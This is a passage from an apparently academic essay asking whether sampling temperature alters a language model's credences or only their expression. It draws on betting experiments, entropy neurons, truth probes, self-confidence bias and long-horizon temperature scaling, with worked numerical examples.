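| Price | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| £0.60 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| £0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| £0.80 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| £0.90 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Acceptance rates change with temperature at every price except £0.70. At that price the model's expected gain is zero, so the logits for accepting and refusing are equal, and dividing both by T leaves them equal. The price at which the model is indifferent is its credence, and it is the same at every temperature.

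A researcher who knows neither k nor T can still find that price. Taking the log-odds of acceptance turns the formula into a straight line:

`ln(P / (1 - P)) = (k / T) * (c - x)`

At T = 2, the log-odds are +0.5 at £0.60 and −0.5 at £0.80, so the line crosses zero halfway between them, at £0.70. At T = 0.5, they are +2 and −2, and the line still crosses zero at £0.70. Temperature changes the slope, and therefore how precisely a given number of offers locates the crossing. With 100 offers at each of those two prices, the typical error is about 3 pence at T = 2, 1.6 pence at T = 1 and 1.1 pence at T = 0.5. Bets alone let us estimate k/T but not k and T separately, so they can't distinguish a high temperature from a model that responds weakly to expected gain.

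### What can move the indifference price

The derivation assumes that the two logits are equal when the expected gain is zero. If the model has a general bias toward the word "Accept" that adds 1 to its logit, the gap becomes 10(0.7 − x) + 1, and the model is indifferent at £0.80 at every temperature. So a stable indifference price shows that temperature isn't distorting it, but the price may still differ from the model's credence.

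Selling a ticket on tails as well would expose the bias. The credence in tails is 0.3, but the same bias toward "Accept" raises the indifference price for that ticket to £0.40. The two prices then total £1.20, instead of the £1 they would total without the bias. If the bias is the same for both tickets, subtracting half the excess from each price recovers 0.7 and 0.3. Swapping the two choices' labels between offers is a simpler precaution against a preference for one label.

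Synonyms cause a different problem, because they make the indifference price depend on temperature. Suppose the model has two equally likely words for "accept" and one for "decline", and accepts half the time at £0.70 when T = 1. At T = 0.5 the indifference price falls to £0.67, because a lower temperature favours the most likely word, which at £0.70 is the one for declining. At T = 2 the indifference price rises to £0.77. Restricting the model to one word for each choice avoids this.

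A model might treat the price as evidence, reasoning that a ticket on sale for £0.90 must be a good one. If every price moved the credence halfway towards itself, the acceptance curve would be flatter, but it would still cross one half at £0.70, where the price equals the credence. Written reasoning before the choice is a more serious complication, since the sampled words could change the credence itself. A dislike of gambling would lower the indifference price equally at every temperature.

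### Noise in the choice or a change in the belief

Economists and psychologists have long used this formula to model people's choices. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that a person chooses each option with probability proportional to its strength. The softmax is the case where strength is an exponential function of value. The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula for travellers choosing between a car and a bus. He assumed each option has a value the analyst can estimate plus a random part the analyst can't see, and that the traveller takes the option with the highest total.

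Sampling from a language model works exactly like McFadden's version. Adding an independent random number to each logit and picking the largest total gives the same probabilities as the softmax, if the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. Sampling at temperature T is equivalent to multiplying the random numbers by T. In this description, the logits are the values and temperature is the size of the noise. This fits the expression view well, although the mathematics alone doesn't determine which part is belief and which is noise.

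Smolin and Wilder infer a single credence from a model's stated probabilities and choices. They draw on a condition from Yamin and colleagues (2026), under which an agent that approximately maximises expected utility must become more likely to take an action as its credence in the favourable outcome rises. The betting formula meets this condition at every finite temperature above zero, so changing the temperature doesn't stop the system from behaving like an agent that acts on its beliefs with some randomness.

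A defender of the belief-change view can answer that this begs the question. Dispositionalists judge what a system believes by how it tends to act, and a system that accepts the £0.60 ticket 88% of the time tends to act differently from one that accepts it 62% of the time. If belief is nothing more than such dispositions, the two systems seem to believe different things.

No single change in credence explains the acceptance rates at T = 2 if k = 10 and T = 1 are kept fixed in the calculation. The rate of 0.62 at £0.60 implies a credence of 0.65, while the rate of 0.38 at £0.80 implies a credence of 0.75. The hotter system therefore looks less confident of heads at the lower price and more confident at the higher price. A real loss of confidence would have lowered the acceptance rate at every price. The higher temperature instead makes the system refuse more good bets and take more bad ones,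 which a dispositionalist can call unreliability.

This reply works at moderate temperatures. As T approaches infinity, the system's chance of accepting a ticket approaches one half, whatever the ticket's price, so in the limit its behaviour no longer favours any credence. A strict dispositionalist could say that the system as a whole then has no belief about the coin, even though the network's logits haven't changed. That seems reasonable for someone who attributes beliefs only to whole systems, and it partly supports the view that temperature changes belief. Temperature can remove the grounds for attributing a belief, but in this case it doesn't replace one credence with another.

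### Whether models act on the confidence they report

The formula describes what a model would do if a credence governed its choices. Smolin and Wilder tested whether one does by giving models the same decision in three forms. One form stated a probability threshold for acting, another stated how bad each kind of mistake was relative to the other, and the third was a bet. For example, a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning is above one third, so it should lead to the same choice as a stated threshold of 33.3%. They used four thresholds from 5% to 33.3%.

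Smolin and Wilder then estimated the credence at which each model was equally likely to act or not, on a scale set by its stated probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they show, came closest to the instructed thresholds in all three forms. Qwen3 32B was further away, and Gemma 3 4B further still. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was a bet. This kind of bias would move an indifference price without any change in temperature. They point out that reluctance to bet could be ordinary risk aversion and needn't be irrational.

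For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the model's other answers combined. Asking these models for a number and offering them a bet therefore gave nearly the same reading, which is some evidence that both responses draw on one underlying state. The agreement also held for forms of the decision that weren't included in the fit. In weaker models, the stated number was a much worse predictor, which may be why earlier work was more pessimistic. Smolin and Wilder cite a 2025 study by Pal and colleagues, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, as evidence that models' stated beliefs and actions are inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder ran their experiment only at T = 1, so it doesn't test whether the indifference price stays the same at other temperatures.

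The abstention experiment by Kumaran and colleagues showed a looser connection. Stated confidence and the confidence calculated from token probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each predicted abstention independently of the other. If both measure one credence, at least one of them is very noisy. Alternatively, the decision to answer may depend on two different internal signals, in which case the model has no single degree of confidence.

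Their comparison also bears on which temperature gives the right scale. For GPT-4o, token probabilities corrected with a fitted temperature explained 15.3% of the variation in declining, compared with 6.3% for the uncorrected probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues had fitted the temperature to right and wrong answers, not to the model's decisions, so the improvement wasn't guaranteed. Overconfident probabilities bunch together near 1, and the correction spreads them out, revealing differences that the model's choices seem to track. This is behavioural evidence that T = 1 isn't the best scale for reading GPT-4o's confidence, but too much of the variation is unexplained to show which temperature is best.

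## Temperature set inside the network

The expression view depends on a boundary between the network, which has the beliefs, and the sampler, which only expresses them. But an engineer can move a temperature setting from the sampler into the network without changing any output.

### Saving a temperature into the weights

The network's last step before the softmax multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026), gives the usual formula, which with T for the temperature is

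`p = softmax((W h + b) / T)`

Here h is the activation, the list of numbers the last layer produces for the current position in the text. W is the output matrix, with one row for each token, and b is a bias, one number per token, which some models leave out. Because

`(W h + b) / T = (W / T) h + b / T`

dividing the logits by T gives the same probabilities as dividing every entry of W and b by T and then sampling at 1.

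Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the rows of the unembedding matrix for "mat", "chair" and "train" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which gives the logits 2, 1 and 0. Doubling the rows gives 4, 2 and 0, so "mat" has a probability of 0.867 at T = 1, the same as in the original network at T = 0.5. An engineer could publish a new model with the doubled matrix, and anyone who left its temperature at 1 would be sampling with the same probabilities as the original at 0.5.

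Some models, such as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, use one matrix both to read tokens and to score them, so doubling it would also change how the network reads. The engineer would have to give the network a separate copy for scoring and double only that copy.

The original network at T = 0.5 and the network with the doubled matrix at T = 1 give identical probabilities after every possible text. This is a problem for defenders of the expression view who think weight changes can alter beliefs but temperature never does. If the doubled network has a stronger belief than the original at T = 0.5, the two differ in belief although nothing they write could reveal it. If they have the same belief, some weight changes leave beliefs alone, and the expression view needs a rule for telling which ones do. The belief-change view avoids this problem, as it did with the chat model whose training multiplied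 its logits by 2.5.

The argument from training doesn't by itself justify always reading credences at T = 1. Training selects a combination of weights and temperature, which for the original network is the matrix W with T = 1. The equivalent combination for Doubled is the doubled matrix with T = 2, so reading its credences at T = 1 would give the wrong answer by the same standard that made T = 1 attractive. To avoid this error, a researcher would need to know that somebody had rescaled the matrix after training, and the weights alone might not show it.

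### Ways out of the dilemma

A defender of the expression view can say that beliefs belong to the earlier layers. Cold and Doubled perform the same computation up to the output matrix, so they have the same beliefs. On this view, the probability of "Yes" is only evidence about a credence, and changing the output matrix never counts as changing a belief. If an engineer swapped the rows for "Yes" and "No", the model would reverse its one-word answers but still believe what it believed before. That seems acceptable, since we would say the same of a person who had learned the two words the wrong way round. But it remains unclear how early a layer has to be for beliefs to belong to it.

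Another defence is that multiplying everything by the same number only changes the units. This is true of some rescalings inside a network. Halving an activation and doubling the matrix that multiplies it leaves the result unchanged. Most models also normalise the activation just before the output matrix, dividing it by a measure of its own size. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) multiplied the final activation of Ouro 1.4B, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times, by factors from 0.1 to 10. The model's loss hardly changed, because the normalisation undid the rescaling. In a similar model trained without the final normalisation, the loss depended strongly on the scale.

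The size of an activation before normalisation is only a choice of units, but the size of the logits isn't, because doubling the matrix changes the odds of "mat" over "chair". Similarly, if someone converts a thermostat's sensor to Fahrenheit but leaves the cut-off at 20, the sensor still registers the same warmth, but the heating stays off. This comparison supports the expression view only if the belief corresponds to what the sensor registers, which again assumes that belief belongs to the earlier layers.

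Keeling and Street's point that users set the temperature from outside the model doesn't help here. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also change its weights, and what a model believes shouldn't depend on who has permission to edit it.

A belief should respond to evidence. A sampler's temperature is the same whether the text is about films or coins, so it carries no information about either. The doubled matrix also applies the same factor to every text, so both changes count as changes in expression rather than belief. This rule covers Cold and Doubled, but it is harder to apply when the network adjusts something like a temperature for each text.

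### Neurons that work like a temperature

Each layer of a language model adds to a running activation. A neuron computes one number from that activation, called its activity, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looked at neurons with unusually large vectors, which are probably useful because training penalises large weights. One such neuron, in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium model, seemed to do almost nothing because its vector had the most uniform effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. It affects the output through the final normalisation.

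1. The neuron computes its activity from the text so far.
2. It adds its vector, multiplied by that activity, to the running activation.
3. The vector points in a direction to which the output matrix gives almost no weight, so the addition barely changes any logit directly.
4. The addition makes the activation larger.
5. The final normalisation divides the whole activation by its size, which shrinks the part that carries the prediction.
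6. All the logits shrink by about the same factor, so the likeliest token stays the likeliest but has a lower probability.

If the part that carries the prediction has length s, and the neuron adds a vector of length n at right angles to it, the result is the same as sampling at

`T = sqrt(1 + (n / s)^2)`

With s = 3 and n = 4, the activation grows from 3 to 5, which is equivalent to a temperature of 5/3, or about 1.67. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the probability of "mat" falls from 0.665 to 0.541.

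The GPT-2 study tested this by fixing the neuron's activity at higher and higher values and comparing it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The normalisation's divisor and the entropy both rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. The study compares this to raising the temperature by hand. It also found a neuron with a nearly opposite vector that lowered the entropy. But in some cases raising the activity lowered the entropy. Forcing a neuron to a value also doesn't show that the model uses it this way on ordinary text.

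In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied what these "entropy neurons" do on ordinary web text. They found the neurons in seven models, from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA2 7B. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the activation's 768 directions have almost no effect on the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions.

The main experiment measured each neuron's effect on the loss in two ways. The first replaced the neuron's activity with its average over the sample and recorded the change in loss. The second did the same but held the normalisation's divisor at its original value, so that the neuron could affect the logits only directly. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results didn't differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the divisor held fixed, and sometimes nearly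 disappeared. About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect came through the normalisation in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% did in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, so the comparison with temperature is looser for those models.

Unlike a sampler setting, these neurons respond to context. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again. During the repeat, the model could predict each token by copying, and its entropy dropped. One neuron became more active and limited the drop. When they held its activity at or below its average over the first 100 tokens, entropy fell by up to a further 70%, or up to 20% on naturally repeated phrases. The neuron's activity depended on attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. When they disabled three heads that detect repetition, the neuron's activity fell almost to its level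 during the first 100 tokens.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism by replacing the normalisation in GPT-2 models with division by a fixed number, one block at a time, and training the models briefly after each step. In GPT-2 Medium, the three strongest entropy neurons then had no effect on the loss. The model still predicted text almost as well, but it became overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the earlier figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues think the entropy neurons alone can't explain such a large change in confidence.

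*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) disabled entropy neurons in models given prompts that contradicted what they had learned in training. This changed whether the models answered from the prompt or from memory more often than disabling random neurons did. Changing the temperature can't change which token is most likely at a single step, so these neurons do more than flatten the output. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, in base models and their chat-trained versions, and concludes that these neurons can't explain why chat training changes confidence. It compared only the neurons' weights, though, and the same neurons could be more or less active after chat training.

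Language models have another way of becoming less confident. Stolfo and colleagues found "token frequency neurons", which move the output towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in the training text. As the temperature rises without limit, "the" and "Basingstoke" become equally likely, but a model that defaulted to token frequencies would still give "the" a higher probability. Defaulting to frequencies seems a more sensible way for a model of text to become less confident, and no single temperature can reproduce it, because it changes how the tokens rank by probability.

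### Models trained to choose a temperature

Developers can also build the temperature into the network on purpose. In *Contextual Temperature for Language Modeling*, Wang, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) trained a model to compute a separate temperature for every word in the vocabulary, based on the text so far. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, the model had a test perplexity of 53.20, compared with 54.44 for a similar model without learned temperatures. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The average temperature was highest at the start of a sentence and fell as the sentence went on.

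Giving each word its own temperature can change which word is most likely. For example, two words with logits of 2 and 1.5 and temperatures of 4 and 2 have scaled logits of 0.5 and 0.75, so their order reverses. Learned temperatures like these are effectively weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the log loss, and their values depend on the text, so the rule that a belief should respond to evidence doesn't exclude them. A defender of the expression view who wants to exclude every temperature needs another reason, such as the temperature's position in the computation.

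### Less sure, or hedging

Stolfo and colleagues describe the GPT-2 neuron as a hedging mechanism. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "mesotherapy", and the neuron reduced the loss.

In ordinary speech, people can hedge without being in doubt. A forecaster who is sure it will rain may say "probably" to protect her reputation. Log loss doesn't separate hedging from doubt, because the average loss is lowest when each token's probability equals its true frequency. If repeated phrases continue as before 95% of the time, a probability of 0.95 is both the best protection against large losses and the right degree of confidence. So training doesn't reward a base model for flattening its output more than its errors justify,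 and calling the neuron a hedge doesn't show that the model has a more confident view than its output expresses.

The difference matters when training rewards something other than accurate probabilities. A researcher could train two copies of a model with different penalties for confident mistakes. If the copy with the heavier penalty gave flatter probabilities but accepted the same bets and declined the same questions as the other copy, it would be hedging. If its bets and refusals changed in line with its probabilities, it would be better described as less sure, or at least more cautious in general. Offering it bets on both sides of a question, like the tickets on heads and tails, would help to distinguish caution from doubt.

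Another test would be to disable the entropy neurons and check whether the model's stated confidence changes, but this test is biased toward finding no change. A neuron in the last layer affects only the token the model is currently choosing, because no later layer receives its output and attention heads at later tokens use only what enters their own layer. Disabling the neuron while the model writes an answer therefore can't change the confidence it states afterwards, unless the answer itself changes. In this respect the neuron is like the sampler's temperature, since the rest of the network doesn't use the flattened probabilities.

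The signal that drives the neuron might be such a state. In GPT-2 Small, the heads that detect repetition are in the middle of the network, so many later computations can use their output. If changing a signal like that altered a model's entropy, stated confidence and bets together, the flattening would seem to reflect real doubt. GPT-2 Small is too weak for most of these tests, so researchers would have to find the equivalent signal in a larger model.

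*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a distinction from neuroscience. On a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signals that drive the choice, so a model's stated confidence would be read from its token probabilities. On a second-order account, confidence also depends on separate signals that correlate with the ones that drive the choice. If the second-order account is right, flattening the token probabilities could leave the model's confidence unchanged.

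There is some evidence for separate signals. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) read a small set of neurons before a model began its answer. Across four small models and two sets of problems, these neurons gave better confidence estimates on average than the next token's probability or the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence may not help much in small models. Ferdous got a usable figure from SmolVLM, another small model that accepts images, in only one of five attempts. SmolVLM's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones at better than chance in all 19 conditions, though several of those results were within the margin of error.

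### Reading belief from the middle layers

If a model's beliefs are present in the network before the output, probes of its internal activity should be able to detect them. For a given text, a probe on a middle layer gives the same result at every temperature, because T plays no part in the computation up to that layer. It also gives the same result for Cold and Doubled.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the network instead of relying on behaviour, because the usual ways of eliciting people's credences are to offer bets or pay for accurate forecasts, and a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They look for an internal mechanism that marks claims as true or false and helps to determine the output.

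They set four conditions for treating a representation as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. Coherence requires it to respect logic and probability, and to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. Uniformity requires the same method of reading it to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it works out what to write. They accept that models may have no such representation, in which case they think it wouldn't be very useful to say that models have beliefs.

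Probes have often failed these tests. Azaria and Mitchell's probes, trained for accuracy alone, did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned something that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

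Coherence can't rule out a signal that tracks "most Westerners believe this" instead of "this is true", because it could pass many of the same consistency checks. Uniformity is also in doubt, because Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activity that separates true from false can differ between positive and negative sentences about the same cities. They also tested use by altering the activity along such directions and checking whether the model's true-or-false judgements changed. Herrmann and Levinstein think a general test of use isn't possible yet, because nobody fully understands how a model produces text.

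Later work is more encouraging. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* trained probes on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and applied them to its chat-trained version. They were 81% to 99% accurate across six sets of statements, always within 3.8 points of probes trained on the chat version itself. Adding the base model's truth direction to the chat model's activity also changed its "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers about as well as adding the chat model's own direction did. The refusal direction transferred poorly. The chat model refused every harmless request when the researchers added its own refusal direction, but only 8% when they added the base model's, which shows that the test can detect directions that don't transfer.

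This supports the idea that chat training changes how a model expresses its beliefs more than it changes the beliefs. But the result concerns only the direction that separates true statements from false ones. Chat training could move a particular claim from the true side to the false side without changing that direction.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes on 12 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters to sort statements about cities, medicines and word meanings into true, false and neither. They also probed conditional statements of the form "Given x, P" and measured how far the probabilities would have to move to become coherent. The probabilities were seldom exactly coherent, and the median distance was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject. The test checked coherence between pairs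 of statements, not across the whole set.

Dies and colleagues then measured how stable each belief was. For each claim P that the probe classed as believed, they calculated how often P's probability stayed above the model's threshold for belief given another claim, leaving out claims the probe classed as disbelieved. This is close to Hofweber and colleagues' idea that a stronger belief is harder to give up. The probability of P alone typically explained less than half of the variation in stability. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more on average than more stable ones with similar probabilities when a user repeatedly challenged them. If strength of belief includes this resilience, rescaling a probability doesn't measure it, because two claims with the same probability would have equal probabilities at any temperature.

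The link between stability and behaviour is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the models use what the probes detect. Claims that were unusually stable in one model also tended to be so in others. Dies and colleagues note that this could come from the claims or the measuring method rather than from anything inside the models.

Locating belief upstream also doesn't remove the problem of scale. A simple probe multiplies the activity h by a direction t and turns the result into a probability with the logistic function σ:

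`p = σ(h · t)`

Doubling the length of the truth direction t changes a probability of 0.80 to 0.94, just as halving the temperature does for a yes-or-no question, so the length of t sets the probe's own temperature. Researchers choose this temperature by training or calibrating the probe on statements they already know to be true or false. As with an image classifier's fitted temperature, the resulting probability may be the researcher's credence given the activity, rather than the model's. Evidence about how the model uses the activity could supply a scale that belongs to the model. For example, a researcher could push the activity along t, record the prices at which the model accepts a bet on the statement, and check whether they match the probe's probabilities.

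## A long answer, where each sampled word becomes input

Temperature affects the choice of one token at a time, but its effects last through a long answer because each sampled token becomes part of the network's input. An ordinary sampler can't affect the network's later states in any other way. If a researcher saves an answer generated at T = 1.5 and feeds it back through the same network with the sampler set to 0.2, the network will compute the same logits at every position as it did the first time.

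### A different belief or a different text

Suppose a model answers "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" by first writing a sentence about who directed the film, and a single token determines which sentence it writes. With probability 0.8 it writes that the credits name Fincher, and "Yes" then has a probability of 0.95. With probability 0.2 it writes that the film was Ridley Scott's, and "Yes" then has a probability of 0.20. Overall, the model answers "Yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.80.

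At T = 0.5 the share of "Yes" answers rises to 0.94, for two reasons. First, the model now writes the first memory 94% of the time, which would raise the share to 0.91 even if the last step stayed at T = 1. Second, the sampler sharpens the choice between "Yes" and "No", which accounts for the rest of the rise. The first effect changes the probability the network gives "Yes" before temperature is applied, which is now 0.95 more often and 0.20 less often. The second effect is the familiar case, and a defender of the expression view will say that it changes only the answer.

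Even so, the model responds to each memory exactly as it did before, and temperature has changed only which memory it responds to. If someone tosses a coin to decide which of two newspapers to read, biasing the coin will probably change what she believes at the end of the day, but only through what she reads. This is consistent with the expression view, as long as that view is only that temperature doesn't change the model's beliefs while the text stays the same. On the belief-change view, a new temperature gives the model new credences even when the text is the same, and effects that pass through the text don't support that claim.

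The model's own sentence may not count as evidence, since the model gained no new information about the film by writing it. The sentence might work more like a commitment. Once the text says that the film was Scott's, a continuation that agrees is more likely than one that contradicts it. A researcher could try to separate evidence from commitment by attributing the same sentence to someone else. Any extra influence the sentence has when the model appears to have written it would come from commitment, or from some other tendency to rely on its own words.

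### Confidence in an answer that looks like the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran nearly this comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using six open-weight chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They showed each model a multiple-choice question from MMLU with one of the four options as the proposed answer, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. The proposed answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. They did this for all four options, so the models judged wrong answers as well as right ones.

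They measured confidence as the probability of the word "true", as a stated percentage, and as a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much higher confidence was, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

| Measure of confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | +0.158 | +0.076 |
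| Stated percentage | +0.181 | +0.112 |
| Phrase on a scale | +0.268 | +0.222 |

Every open model showed the increase on every measure. The same pattern appeared on school mathematics, on questions about common misconceptions and on MMLU questions without listed options. Calibration was worse too. Total confidence in the four options, which should be 100%, ranged across measures from 198% to 315% for answers in the model's turn and from 135% to 243% for answers in the user's message.

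The prompts differed in wording as well as in the position of the answer. When asking for a percentage, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may explain part of the gap.

The researchers suggest that a model trusts its own writing because it assumes it wouldn't have written an answer it doubted. That assumption is less reliable at higher temperatures. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at T = 1, it writes the likelier one 94% of the time at T = 0.5 but only 67% of the time at T = 2. A model that trusts its own writing equally at every temperature will therefore be too confident in the unlikely answers it writes at high temperatures. The researchers didn't vary the temperature in their experiment, and they chose the answers themselves, so an answer's appearance in the model's turn was no evidence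 that the model would have written it.

### One early word and the answers behind it

An early word also limits which answers the model can still give. Suppose the first word is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A leads to ten equally likely answers, each with an overall probability of 0.06, and B leads to a single answer with probability 0.4. The table compares applying temperature to each token with applying it once to whole answers.

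| Temperature | Each A answer, token-level | B's answer, token-level | Each A answer, answer-level | B's answer, answer-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T → 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.31 | 0.018 | 0.82 |
| T = 1 | 0.060 | 0.40 | 0.060 | 0.40 |
| T = 2 | 0.055 | 0.45 | 0.079 | 0.21 |
| T → ∞ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

Lowering the token-level temperature to 0.5 makes B's answer less likely, because the sampler compares only the first words, and A has a probability of 0.6 while B has 0.4. Lowering the answer-level temperature makes B's answer much more likely, because its probability of 0.40 is nearly seven times the 0.06 of an answer that starts with A. Greedy decoding picks A first and ends with an answer that had a probability of 0.06, even though B's answer is the model's most likely one.

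*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) calls the token-level method "myopic". In its example, a model gives "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" a probability of 0.3 each, and irrelevant answers share the remaining 0.1. Lowering the temperature at the token level would suppress the irrelevant answers, but it would also suppress "close door", because "tap" has a probability of 0.6 as the first word. Lowering it at the answer level would leave the three actions equally likely.

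The answer-level method does not necessarily show what the model believes, because answer-level temperature, like token-level temperature, acts on strings of text without taking account of which strings mean the same thing. If the ten A answers are ten different names, B's answer is the most probable. If they are ten ways of saying the same thing, the model favours that thing by 0.6 to 0.4, but an answer-level temperature of 0.5 cuts its share to 0.18. Answer-level cooling can therefore reverse a preference between meanings, just as token-level cooling reversed the preference for yes when the model had several words for it.

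### How a warmer model can give less varied answers

Raising the temperature always increases entropy at a single step, but raising a token-level temperature can lower the entropy of whole answers. In the two-branch example, the entropy of the eleven answers is 3.19 bits at T = 0.5, 2.96 at T = 1 and 2.82 at T = 2. It falls because the model chooses B more often at higher temperatures, and B leads to only one answer.

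The ten A answers are exactly tied, so lowering the temperature never makes one more likely than another, but the effect doesn't depend on exact ties. In a toy model by Mattei and Loureiro, an answer consists of two tokens, each 0 or 1.

1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51.
2. After a 1, the second token is close to a fair coin flip, since it is 1 with probability 0.51.
3. After a 0, the second token is almost certain, since it is 1 with probability only 0.01.

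The total entropy is the entropy of the first token plus the average entropy of the second. At T = 0.1 the first token is 1 about 60% of the time, and the second is then still a 60:40 choice, so the total is 1.55 bits. At T = 0.5 the first token is 1 only 52% of the time. The model then more often takes the branch where the second token is predictable, and the total falls to 1.52 bits. Raising the temperature further increases the total again. The numbers are invented and the fall is small, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much the effect matters in real models. But the example shows that a higher temperature doesn't always make answers more varied, so a researcher who measures the entropy of whole answers can't assume that a cooler model will look more certain.

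With an answer-level temperature, entropy would rise steadily as the temperature increased, because the proof for a single step would apply to the whole list of answers. Deployed systems don't use one because it would require summing over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible answers of 20 tokens. A token-level temperature requires only one sum over the vocabulary at each step.

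Karan and Du's sampler approximates an answer-level temperature without any training, whereas Shih and colleagues train the model to do it. They weight each training text by its probability under the original model raised to the power 1/T − 1, so at T = 0.5 a text that is twice as probable counts twice as much. To keep training stable, they compute these probabilities over a limited number of upcoming tokens and cap extreme weights. On a multiple-choice test of analogies, the method improved GPT-2's accuracy by 10% compared with token-level temperature. Retraining is another way to build a temperature into the network's weights.

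### Answers after written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens, so temperature has many chances to change the result. Yet average accuracy changes little across the usual range of temperatures. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, collected 1,024 reasoning texts per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature on five sets of problems.

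Smaller comparisons mostly agree. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the long-reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 75.4% at T = 0.6 and 76.0% at T = 1, though the smaller Qwen3-1.7B improved from 34.0% to 38.1%. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared T = 0 with T = 1 for four models on 1,094 questions, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for each. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49, 50, 50 and 46 correct answers out of 156 at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. It suggests that accuracy drops at T = 1 because randomness makes the reasoning incoherent, but a difference of four answers could easily be chance.

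The effect of one token on the next is easier to see at temperatures outside the usual range. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested six models on competition mathematics at T = 1.3. With a cut-off that discards tokens whose logits are too far below the largest, accuracy was 40.2%, about the same as the 39.6% at T = 1. With top-p set to 0.95, it fell to 27.4%. The drop therefore seems to come more from the occasional very unlikely token, which the model then has to continue from, than from flatter odds among plausible tokens.

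A model can get stuck in a loop at a temperature of zero, also called greedy decoding. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with its weights compressed to two bits each. With greedy decoding, 28.8% of its answers contained loops and its accuracy was 60.6%. At a temperature of 0.6, 18.0% contained loops and its accuracy was 65.0%. A repeated passage makes another repetition more likely, and greedy decoding never picks the less likely token that would break the pattern. Compression this severe damages a model, so uncompressed models may loop much less.

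Averages can also hide opposite effects on different questions. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) estimated the chance of a right answer to each question at 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, typically from 1,500 samples at each. Nearly all the questions fell into two groups. If the model answered correctly at T = 0, its chance of being right started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose. If it answered wrongly, the chance started at 0, rose to a single peak and then fell.

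For an answer that is a single token, this pattern follows from the softmax. Writing β for 1/T, z for the token's logit and p for its probability,

`d ln(p) / dβ = z - average logit`

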